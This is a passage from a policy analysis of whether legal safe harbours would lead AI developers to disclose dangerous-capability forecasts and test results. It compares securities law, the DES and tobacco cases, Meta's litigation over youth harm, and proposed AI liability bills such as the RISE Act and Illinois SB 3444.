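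The Act has not ended lawsuits over forecasts. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes both financial projections and shareholder lawsuits about them as routine. The Act has also not made warnings informative in general. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) reports that Atkins, the SEC's chairman, complained in February 2026 that risk factors were "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". Companies list generic hazards, from natural disasters to political tension, so that nobody can say they failed to warn.

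Atkins suggested moving such hazards into a general list that companies or the SEC would maintain, and raised the possibility of a new safe harbour against lawsuits over risk disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that the law firm Jones Day wanted to require investors to prove that managers disbelieved their own risk disclosures or left out facts. That would extend something like the knowledge route from forecasts to the warnings that accompany them. Norges Bank Investment Management, a large investor, replied that investors need to know how each company is exposed to a risk, even when many companies share it.

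In May 2026 the SEC also proposed an offering reform that, by its own estimate, would more than triple the number of companies that enjoy the full set of registration and communication benefits (Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues, *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*). WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026) summarises another SEC proposal from that year, which would let companies report results every six months instead of every three, so investors would wait longer to compare a forecast with the outcome.

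### Why a dangerous capability is harder to forecast than a profit

Even with half-yearly reports, investors would soon find out whether Baxter's revenue had grown by 12 per cent. Accountants have agreed ways of measuring revenue, and an auditor checks the figure. A company that forecasts badly loses credibility with people whose money it needs. The 1995 Act could give forecasts generous protection because companies already had this reason to forecast carefully.

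Forecasts of dangerous capabilities have much weaker checks. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will not be able to break into a well-defended computer network. Whether tests confirm the prediction depends partly on how hard the testers try. A model that fails with basic tools and one attempt may succeed with better software around it and a hundred attempts. A developer that would rather not find the capability can make its forecast look accurate by testing lightly.

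The forecast may also change the outcome. If the developer reports a high risk and the regulator insists on extra safeguards, the capability may never appear in the released model. Nobody can then tell whether the forecast was too pessimistic or the safeguards worked. Even a forecast about something fairly public can be hard to settle. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new theorems, the author decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but later looked more closely and found the matter more ambiguous.

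Companies also differ in how much they want to disclose their forecasts. Baxter had good reason to publish one, since investors reward companies that promise growth. An AI developer can expect no such reward for telling a regulator that its next product might be dangerous, and the regulator may block the release. The 1995 Act removed an obstacle to forecasts that companies already wanted to publish, but a safe harbour for capability forecasts would also have to give developers a reason to share them.

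### How far off have AI forecasts been?

Honest forecasters have made large errors about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Two of his forecasts were far too low, even though they were more bullish than most. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

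The errors were greater for rare achievements. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7 per cent, an estimate he calls "woefully off". He also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

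The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found much the same in a tournament it ran in 2022. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

Some forecasts were too fast, including *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that predicted very rapid progress. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated revenue, as Todd points out. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around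 $65 billion.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent in one survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent at the end of 2025, close to the actual 40.7 per cent. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking, was 20 percentage points too low, an error that matters more to a regulator concerned with misuse.

Honest developers can make errors this large, so a rule that punished developers for being wrong would punish many that had done their best. But a developer that deliberately reported a low figure could cite the same record of errors as an excuse.

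Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress, and had predicted it better than superforecasters or the public. Seeing unreleased models presumably helped them, which is why a regulator would want their forecasts. But their audiences included investors and customers, who like to hear that the product will soon be much more capable. Company leaders have a reason to predict less progress when they are speaking to a regulator that can delay a release.

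### Reporting 10 per cent, "possible" or nothing

Suppose a developer privately sees a 10 per cent chance that, within a year, its models will be able to carry out a major cyberattack without expert help. If they can, there is a one-in-four chance that somebody uses them for an attack costing the victims $2 billion. The chance of such an attack is therefore 2.5 per cent, and the expected harm is $50 million.

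The developer can report its 10 per cent estimate, tell the regulator that the capability is "possible", or report nothing. Suppose that, if an attack happens, a developer that reported nothing has a 20 per cent chance of having to pay the full damages, because the victims may still find its internal estimate in discovery. The chance is 25 per cent if it said "possible" and 40 per cent if it reported the number. The regulator's response costs the developer an expected $2 million after a report of "possible", which is too vague to act on, and $30 million after a report of 10 per cent, because the developer may have to delay a release.

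| Rule | Report nothing | Report "possible" | Report 10% | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $10m | $14.5m | $50m | Nothing |
| Victims cannot use the forecast as evidence | $10m | $12m | $40m | Nothing |
| Any forecast removes all liability for the attack | $10m | $2m | $30m | "Possible" |
| Only a numerical forecast removes the liability | $10m | $14.5m | $30m | Nothing |
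| Only a numerical forecast removes the liability, and the regulator's response to it costs $8m | $10m | $14.5m | $8m | 10% |

A copy of the 1995 safe harbour would leave the developer in the top row. It would protect the developer from lawsuits by investors misled by the forecast, but not from lawsuits by people whose systems the model attacked.

A reported probability of 10 per cent would be very useful to those victims, because the Hand formula for negligence requires a probability of harm, which is normally the hardest part to establish. Their lawyers could argue that any safeguard that would have stopped the attack was worth having if it cost less than $50 million. They could not do this calculation with a report that said only that an attack was "possible". Viscusi's experiments on cost-benefit analysis suggest that a jury might also react badly to the number itself.

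Lawsuits make up $20 million of the $50 million cost of disclosing the forecast, compared with $200 million of the $220 million cost of disclosing the worrying test result in the earlier example. The developer pays damages over the forecast only if the capability arrives, somebody misuses it and the victims win in court, whereas the regulator can delay the release immediately. A safe harbour that covers only liability therefore offers less to a developer with a forecast than to one with a test result.

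A penalty for concealment would have to be large for the same reason. If the authorities discover one concealed forecast in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million for the developer to report its forecast of 10 per cent instead of nothing. Preventing victims from using the forecast as evidence would lower that only to $300 million. The rule would also have to treat reporting only "possible" as a failure to report, or the developer would do that instead.

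Honest reporting has some benefits that the table omits. It may help to show that the developer took reasonable care. A warned government could also help power companies or hospitals strengthen their defences, reducing the damage the developer might have to pay for. But there is a 90 per cent chance that the capability will not arrive within the year, and people may then dismiss the developer as alarmist, even though nine in ten forecasts that give a 10 per cent chance ought to turn out this way.

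Even the rule in the bottom row has a serious flaw. Requiring a number prevents vagueness but makes understatement more attractive. The developer could report 1 per cent, and if the regulator responded to that as mildly as to "possible", the developer would gain full immunity for $2 million.

### Protecting the method

A safe harbour could reduce understatement by protecting a developer that follows a sound forecasting method, whatever number the method produces. Viscusi's proposed safe harbour for car makers' risk analyses has a similar design. An AI developer would file its assumptions about computing power, recent test results and the rate of improvement, and explain how it combined them.

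A regulator can learn more from the reasoning behind a forecast than from the number. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and that he did not know whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. His forecast of 32 per cent for FrontierMath was a compromise between two quite different futures. A regulator could not have known this from the number alone, but with the calculation it could have prepared for faster progress.

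A developer can follow an approved forecasting method and still choose inputs that lead to a convenient answer. An official method could also quickly become outdated. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025, and a safe harbour tied to the older approach would have rewarded developers for repeating them.

Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. The January 2026 forecast in *Hurtling through 2026* of how long a software task AI could complete looked clearly too conservative by early March. The 1995 Act imposes no duty to update forecasts, which is tolerable when the next set of results is three months away. For AI, it would make more sense for protection to lapse if the developer obtains important new results and does not revise its forecast, much as the warnings in *Asher* became doubtful once the risks had changed.

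### Filing forecasts in confidence

Confidential filing addresses Easterbrook's worry that detailed assumptions help competitors, and it spares the developer an immediate reaction from the press or the stock market. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing training details only with government, but sharing evidence of danger with other developers too. A forecast that the next training run will probably produce a model with dangerous hacking skills contains both kinds of information. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and do not propose a precise boundary. It would be safer to share forecasts only with government at first.

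They also propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. This would avoid the free-riding possible under the US scheme for sharing information about cyber threats. It would encourage developers to file information, though not necessarily precise information.

Secrecy does not reduce the cost of the regulator's response, which was the largest item in the example. To reduce that cost, the regulator would have to commit to a mild first step, such as more frequent testing or warning the operators of vulnerable systems, and to delay a release only if test results justified it. The cost of reporting might then fall low enough to make honest reporting worthwhile. But the regulator would give up the power to act early on a forecast alone, and a capability that emerged suddenly could cause harm before the tests confirmed it.

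### Scoring the numbers later

A regulator could also ask for probabilities or ranges and score them once the outcome is known. The usual measure for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A developer that believes an event has a 10 per cent chance of occurring and reports that figure has an expected score of 0.09. If it reports 1 per cent instead, its expected score worsens to about 0.098. Honest reporting gives the best expected score, but only by a small margin, so the score on a single forecast reveals almost nothing about whether the developer was honest.

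A regulator can learn more from many forecasts than from one. Suppose a developer reports a 1 per cent chance for each of twenty independent capabilities when the true chance of each is 10 per cent. Two or more of them will appear about 61 per cent of the time. If the reported figure were right, two or more would appear less than 2 per cent of the time, so the regulator would have good grounds to investigate. In the other 39 per cent of cases, it would have no such grounds.

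This calculation overstates how well the method works, because AI capabilities are not independent. One improvement in training can produce several of them, and most forecasters in recent years were wrong in the same direction at the same time, so twenty surprises might be evidence of only one mistake. The score is also useful only if the regulator writes the questions and outside testers determine the answers. A developer that chose the questions could pick easy ones, and a developer that ran the tests could fail to find capabilities it had predicted would be absent.

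A regulator might not have to wait for the outcome if it could compare the developer's forecast with an independent one. Independent forecasts have become much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* more cautiously calls its results a draw. But Alexander lists conditional questions, about what will happen if something else happens first, among the remaining challenges. Many of a regulator's questions take this form, such as what a model will be able to do if the developer trains it with ten times the computing power. Outsiders also lack the developer's unpublished results, so a gap between the two forecasts would justify questions but would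 not prove dishonesty.

### Removing protection from known falsehoods

A final condition, based on the knowledge route in the 1995 Act, could be that a developer keeps its protection if its forecast was wrong but loses it if it knew the forecast was false. This would suit a field in which honest people are often badly wrong. The FRONTIER Act, one of the proposals for AI, has a similar good-faith exception.

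It is difficult to prove what a developer believed. An event's occurrence does not show that a forecast probability of 1 per cent was false. The best evidence would be an internal document giving 10 per cent, but the investors in *Slayton* lost because they could not set out enough facts about what American Express knew. Copying the 1995 Act closely would create another gap, since a company is liable only if an executive officer who made or approved the statement knew the truth. An AI developer could therefore escape liability even if all its researchers believed in a 10 per cent chance, provided the executive who signed the report had deliberately not asked them.

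A better rule would count the knowledge of the people who prepared the forecast, and would require the developer to file their individual estimates with the official figure. If five researchers had written down numbers between 8 and 15 per cent, the developer would have to explain why it reported 1 per cent. The regulator should also be able to inspect the working papers without first showing fraud, or it would face the same obstacle as the investors. Researchers who expected an inspection might still discuss their real views aloud and write down something safer, as Meta's researchers said its lawyers had advised. They would therefore need their own protection for telling the regulator that they did not believe the filed number.

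## Why do safe harbours lose force when harm is spread over many people?

Protection from lawsuits is worth only what the lawsuits would have cost. The developer with a worrying test result expected to lose $50 million by staying silent, so it would accept a regulatory response costing $20 million in exchange for immunity. This assumes that the people harmed would claim the full $500 million. Suppose instead that ten million people lose $50 each. The total harm is still $500 million, but people claim only 5 per cent of it.

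When the harm is spread over many people, the damages at stake, L, fall from $500 million to $25 million. The developer has a one-in-ten chance of paying them, so its expected cost of staying silent is now $2.5 million. Disclosure would still cost it $20 million even with complete immunity, so it stays silent, and a legislature has no further immunity to offer.

| Share of the $500m harm that people claim | Silence | Disclosure, 90% of liability removed | Disclosure, all liability removed | Cheapest choice |
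|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50m | $40m | $20m | Disclosure under either safe harbour |
| 50% | $25m | $30m | $20m | Disclosure only with complete immunity |
| 5% | $2.5m | $21m | $20m | Silence |

Complete immunity produces the result only if people claim for more than 40 per cent of the harm, and the 90 per cent safe harbour does so only if they claim for more than two-thirds.

Diffuse harm does make a penalty for concealment easier to set. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery and no safe harbour, the penalty had to exceed $1.7 billion in the original example. When harm is diffuse, $275 million is enough, because disclosure leads to few lawsuits. Complete immunity lowers that only to $175 million. Most of the loss from disclosure now comes from the regulator's response. If that response were mild, a modest incentive could work, as the EPA's reduced penalties did for late chemical studies.

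### Why most of the harm never reaches a court

The simplest reason for a low L is that nobody pays a lawyer several hundred dollars to recover $50, and a lawyer who works for a share of the damages will not take the case either. This is true even when the victim can prove everything.

The need to prove causation can defeat claims for much larger losses. US courts generally require a plaintiff to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 people develop an illness anyway, and a product raises the number to 150. If a million people use it, 15,000 fall ill, and the product causes 5,000 of those illnesses. That is only a third, and no user can tell whether the product caused their own illness. A court that relied on these statistics alone would award nothing. If the manufacturer holds a study that identifies which users the product injured, disclosure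 could expose it to thousands of claims it would otherwise never face. A safe harbour would remove that risk, but would still give the manufacturer no positive reason to share the study.

Delay also weakens the threat of liability. At 7 per cent interest, an expected payment of $50 million in 30 years is worth about $6.6 million today, well below the cost of the regulator's response. The executives who decide whether to disclose may have retired by then, and plaintiffs may have lost their records or missed the deadline for suing.

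If several companies contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. A teenager who spent years on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube may be able to show that social media made her ill, but not which service did.

Finally, the law does not compensate some losses at all, so L is zero for them. A worker who loses income because their employer buys a cheaper machine has no claim against the machine's maker, however large the loss. Courts also often refuse damages for distress without physical injury, or for purely financial losses.

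### When the damages exceed the company's assets

At the other extreme, a catastrophe would produce plenty of lawsuits, but the damages could so far exceed even a large company's assets that immunity would matter as little to it as to the earlier start-up. A company with assets of $2 billion might have a product with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of harm. It can lose no more than $2 billion, so its expected loss is $2 million, and the other $98 billion of harm does not affect its decision. Warning the regulator would cost it $20 million, ten times what immunity could save. A company able to pay in full would expect to lose $100 million, so the same immunity would be worth far more to it than the warning would cost.

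*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warns of failures too large for any victim or insurer to absorb. It presents a model bill that would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. Victims would find it easier to win their cases, but they still could not collect more than the company could pay. Another provision might help more, by making every developer in a model's chain of development liable for the whole sum. Victims of a small company could then collect from a larger one whose model it had adapted.

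The largest AI developers could pay far more than $2 billion, but much of their value lies in their share price, which would fall sharply after a disaster.

### DES and the missing manufacturer

Courts have sometimes changed the rules so that companies must take account of harm spread over many people. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and some of the women's daughters later developed cancer. As *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)* recounts, Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers sued several DES producers in California, but because many companies had sold the drug, they could not identify which had made the pills their mothers took. The state's highest court allowed plaintiffs in this position to recover from each producer in proportion to its share of the market.

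A company with a tenth of the sales could previously expect to pay almost nothing. Under the new rule it would pay roughly a tenth of the damages, which is about a tenth of the harm.

The rule could also make a safe harbour work better, because each company has to worry about what its rivals will disclose. Suppose the total harm is $500 million and a company's share is $50 million. If every company stays silent, it expects to pay $5 million, which is less than the $20 million the regulator's response would cost it. But because they all sold the same drug, one company's disclosure would lead the regulator to act against the whole market and raise everyone's chance of paying damages to 40 per cent. A company that stayed silent while a rival disclosed would then expect to pay $40 million, whereas disclosing first, with immunity, would cost it only $20 million. A company that expects a rival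 to disclose therefore has a reason to disclose first.

Courts have mostly refused to extend market-share liability to products that vary between makers. DES was the same drug whoever sold it, so market share was a fair measure of the harm each company had done. AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so a developer with a tenth of the market might be responsible for half the harm or none.

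### What the tobacco companies knew

From the 1950s until the mid-1990s, smokers and their families filed hundreds of lawsuits against cigarette makers, which paid no damages in any of them. Smokers usually knew which brand they had smoked, but the companies disputed the science, and jurors tended to hold smokers responsible for their own choices.

The science was less disputed inside the companies. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. The company stopped him from publishing and closed his laboratory in 1984. He told Congress ten years later that managers had been worried about lawsuits.

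Cigarette companies feared lawsuits despite their good record in court, because cigarettes were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year and even a small chance of paying for that was frightening. A liability shield can therefore be valuable even when liability is unlikely, if the total harm is large enough, which the diffuse-harm argument overlooks. It is more doubtful that a shield would have led to the disclosure of DeNoble's results, because immunity would not have replaced the sales a company stood to lose by announcing that its main product was addictive.

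### Meta's studies of its users

In 2020 scientists at Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who gave up Facebook for a week. Those participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing Meta allege that it shut the project down and withheld the findings. Meta has said it ended the study because the method was flawed. According to LegalReader, one employee asked whether hiding bad results that later leaked would "look like tobacco companies doing research".

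Other studies did leak in September 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave Congress and the press a large collection of internal documents. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), the documents included 19 studies of teenagers' mental and physical health.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by asking his senior managers whether the company should stop researching harm to users' mental health (Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*). He wrote in an email that Apple did not seem to study such things, and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them" (9to5Mac, *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*). He also complained that Meta attracted more criticism because it reported more child abuse images than other companies. Zuckerberg described in writing the advantage of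 ignorance that Wagner had to infer from chemical makers' missing research.

It is harder to establish whether Meta then did less research. Managers discussed centralising control of sensitive studies, outsourcing them or disbanding some teams, and favoured centralising, according to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*. Cayce Savage, a former Meta researcher, said in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that lawyers had prohibited some topics. She said they had stopped her from doing original research on harm to children who used the company's virtual reality headsets, so she read public app reviews instead. The researchers' messages in the District of Columbia's lawsuit also suggest that research was restricted.

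Meta says it remains committed to research, and nobody appears to have published a count of its studies before and after the leak. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Meta tightened control over which subjects its staff could study and who could see the results. The leak cannot explain everything, since the Facebook experiment ended a year earlier.

Fear of damages was probably not the main motive in 2021. Zuckerberg's email was about criticism, and the states did not sue until 2023. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a Meta data analyst later told a Tennessee jury the company should keep user research internal because outsiders had misinterpreted the leaked studies. Immunity from lawsuits would not have addressed the concern about misinterpretation.

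Outsiders learned about the research anyway. *Mountains of Evidence*, published by After Babel, describes a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies, all of which became public through whistleblowers or litigation.

### One plaintiff at a time

The first of the individual lawsuits to reach trial ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. A 20-year-old woman known as KGM said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed jurors internal documents about Meta's efforts to attract and keep young users. Meta replied that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", an argument that raises the problems of both causation and many contributors. The jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent. Meta appealed in July.

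*Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that thousands of similar cases were pending in October, when two more teenagers settled with Meta just before and during jury selection. Some of the harm is concentrated in these plaintiffs, who describe severe injuries. If 3,000 of them each won $6 million, the total would be $18 billion. The much larger number of teenagers who only slept badly or felt worse about their looks have no realistic case of their own.

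### Adding small claims together

The usual reply to the diffuse-harm argument is that people can sue together in a class action, where a few plaintiffs represent everyone with the same complaint. If ten million people lose $50 each, a lawyer who would never take a single $50 case may well take one worth $500 million. In the model, a class action that raises the claimed share from 5 to 50 per cent raises the cost of silence to $25 million, which makes complete immunity attractive again.

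Class actions work best when everyone's case is alike. They suit claims over an unlawful $50 charge better than claims over depression, where each person's history differs and a judge may refuse to treat the claims as a group. Companies can also use their terms of service to require customers to accept individual arbitration. The Future of Life Institute's bill would forbid this for catastrophic AI harm.

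State attorneys general can avoid the problem of individual causation. When states sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s, they sought to recover the cost of treating smokers under public health programmes. They did not have to show which patients would have fallen ill anyway, because they could use statistics to establish the extra cost across the population. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, after four decades in which individual smokers had collected nothing.

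In August 2026, a week into a trial in California, Meta agreed to settle the states' case for between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The amount depends partly on whether Meta's competitors accept similar terms. The higher figure is 2,850 times the award in KGM's case. The settlement needed court approval. Bracy's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* reports that it also provides for an independent auditor and a research foundation, to which Meta would supply data from consenting users.

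Statutory penalties go further, because a legislature can set a sum for each violation without requiring proof of loss. In a separate case over privacy and hate speech, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law about 43.9 million times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, Meta would have owed nearly $219.5 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta objected that the state had not shown that any resident saw the misleading statements, relied on them or was harmed, and said it would appeal.

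If each of the ten million people in the example could bring a $570 penalty, L would be $5.7 billion, more than eleven times the harm. Even a 1 per cent chance of paying that would have an expected cost of $57 million, so immunity would be very valuable to the developer if it covered those penalties. A safe harbour that blocks only private damages suits leaves a company exposed to state penalties, so larger state penalties do not make it more attractive.

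These cases also depended partly on what Meta had told the public. A company that publishes a bad result is harder to accuse of hiding it, so claims of deception add more legal risk to staying silent than to disclosing. Such claims can therefore encourage disclosure without any safe harbour. But a company cannot knowingly mislead people about something it has never studied, so a lawyer who read the Meta judgments might advise a client either to publish its research or to stop doing it.

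The payments also arrive late. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, points out that many details behind the New Mexico case had surfaced nearly ten years earlier, and that a product can transform the world before a court decides whether its safeguards were adequate. The states will receive their money over ten years (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta would pay at most $1.7 billion a year, about 1 per cent of its 2024 revenue.

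### Dependence, fraud, persuasion and lost jobs

AI developers may be easier to sue than Meta was. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, but Olson reports that legal experts do not expect it to cover AI models, which produce their own content. This difference matters more for some harms than for others.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot most resembles the harm in the social media cases, and families have already brought wrongful-death suits over chatbots. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) discusses what the Los Angeles verdict could mean for safety lawsuits against AI companies. Causation may be easier to prove than it was for Instagram, because chatbot developers often have a record of the whole conversation. A safe harbour could therefore be very valuable to a developer with test results on suicidal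 users, but it would be far less valuable for results showing that millions of people see their friends slightly less often, unless a state sued on their behalf.

Courts can measure the financial losses from fraud, but the victim of a convincing fake message seldom knows which model wrote it. The person most clearly at fault is a criminal who may be abroad or have no money. A state could sue a developer for exaggerating its safeguards, and would not need to trace each message. If the developer had made no promises, the state would have to show that it broke the law in some other way, and the developer would argue that the criminal was to blame.

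Liability is even harder to apply to persuasion. A model that shifts millions of people's political opinions by a few percentage points could change an election, yet no voter has suffered an injury that a court would compensate. Consumer protection law could apply to a company that falsely advertised its model as neutral. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reports that Meta's chief legal officer called the New Mexico case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech", and an AI developer would surely make the same objection.

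Job losses may be the largest of these harms in monetary terms, but damages law covers almost none of them. Class actions and state lawsuits both require an underlying wrong, and selling a product that does someone's work more cheaply is not one. Suppose a developer forecasts internally that its next model will replace half the country's bookkeepers. It would expect to pay no damages whether or not it published the forecast, so immunity would be worth nothing to it, while publication might lead legislators to tax the model or delay its release.

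## What do the safe harbours proposed for AI offer, and what do they ask in return?

The safe harbours proposed for AI deal with professional mistakes, injuries and catastrophes, so they would not help a developer that expected its model to replace half the country's bookkeepers. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) covers mistakes that AI products make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually called SB 3444, covers catastrophes. California's SB 813 would have protected developers whose models a private body had certified. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would instead compel developers to disclose, and would give its liability protection to the organisations that inspect them.

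| Proposal | Beneficiary | Protection | Condition | Recipient of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | AI developers | No damages for errors when a professional uses the product for a client | Publish a model card, a model specification and guidance on limitations | The public and professional users |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of the largest models | No damages for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, or accept European or federal oversight | The public, or a federal agency |
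| California SB 813 | Developers of certified models | A defence to claims for injury and property damage | Obtain certification from a private body | Mainly the private body |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed inspectors | Almost no damages for catastrophes | Hold a federal licence when inspecting | The Commerce Department, with an edited version for the public |

### Mistakes in professional work

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. Under the bill, if a lawyer relied on an AI product that invented a court case, the client could sue the lawyer but not the developer. The same would apply to a patient whose doctor relied on an AI product that misread a scan.

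To earn this immunity, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release. The model card describes the sources of the training data, the developer's tests, and the product's performance and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden text it receives before a user types anything. The developer may redact trade secrets only if they have nothing to do with safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The developer must also tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses.

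Under the bill, a developer that discovers a serious new kind of failure after release has 30 days to update its documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity for any later harm that the delay causes. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its product sometimes recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and tells nobody. A patient injured on 20 March could not sue the developer, but one injured on 10 April could, if an update would have prevented the injury. A court can decide this without having to guess what a regulator would have done, as it did under Michigan's exception for drugs.

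In the running example, a developer that finds a fault and stays silent past the deadline expects to pay $50 million. If it updates the model card, it owes no damages and loses perhaps $20 million in sales, so it is better off disclosing. But a developer that never looks for the fault keeps its immunity and expects to pay nothing, compared with $10 million under ordinary law. The RISE Act would therefore encourage developers to disclose the faults they know about, but it would also give them more reason than they have now not to look for faults.

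Two provisions limit this problem. The immunity does not cover recklessness, so a developer that ignored an obvious danger could lose it. The model card must also be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's competitors. However, that standard applies to how the developer describes its testing, and a thin model card meets it if every competitor's is also thin. The bill gives no regulator a role, so an injured client's lawyer might be the first person to check the model card.

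The bill's findings make a reasonable case for it. Uncertainty about liability discourages professionals from adopting useful tools, and they cannot judge when to rely on a product if its developer conceals its limitations. Many professionals already have a duty of care and insurance, but a small law firm could have to pay for a fault that affects thousands of users and that only the developer could have found.

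The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. The proposed start date, 1 December 2025, passed without Congress enacting it.

### Catastrophes in Illinois

State senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. It concerns "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

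A developer would be liable for such a catastrophe only if it had caused it intentionally or recklessly. It would have to publish a protocol explaining how it tests for dangers and what it might do about them, and follow that protocol before releasing the model. On release, it would have to publish a summary of its test results and the steps it had taken to address any risks.

Because the shield applies only once harm reaches a minimum amount, a developer that had merely been careless could face claims for all of the damage if its model caused $900 million in property damage, but would owe nothing if the damage reached $1 billion. The shield therefore covers only the largest disasters, where damages are most likely to exceed what a company can pay, so immunity is worth least to the company relative to the harm.

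The bill also gives developers little reason to disclose what they learn after release. A developer that gets a bad result before release has a reason to include it in the summary, because publishing the summary earns the immunity. If it discovers the same danger a month after release, it doesn't have to update the report. In the running example, it would then save $20 million by staying silent. A developer that did nothing about a grave danger might count as reckless, but victims would have to find out what it had known.

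The developer has a lot of discretion even before release. It may redact trade secrets and "proprietary information" without justifying the redactions or sending anyone a complete copy. It can also skip the protocol and report if it does not reasonably foresee that the new model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated. This exemption gives developers an incentive to predict little change in capability, because they then avoid the reporting requirements and keep the shield as long as the prediction was reasonable. Recent forecasts of AI progress have been wrong often enough to make many low predictions look reasonable.

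A developer that already has a suitable protocol could qualify in two other ways. It could agree to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements, or sign an agreement with a US federal agency. That agreement would have to give the agency access to the developer's models for research and testing, and allow the government to release information about its evaluations of models that are already public. The developer would certify to the Illinois attorney general that the agreement met these terms, and a false certification would violate the act.

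The federal route comes closer than anything else in these bills to rewarding a developer for cooperating with a regulator. The agency would get access to the models and could run new tests, but the developer would not have to hand over its own test data, including failed experiments, incident records and forecasts. The drafting is also loose, because a developer that takes this route is "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection that contains the shield, including the part about intent and recklessness. A company could argue that signing the agreement protected it even if it had been reckless, though a court might well reject that reading.

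OpenAI supported the bill. The strongest argument for it is that a developer could learn in advance what it had to do, instead of waiting for a jury to decide after a disaster whether its precautions had been reasonable. The public would get a safety protocol and test results for every major model, and victims could still sue a developer that caused harm intentionally or recklessly.

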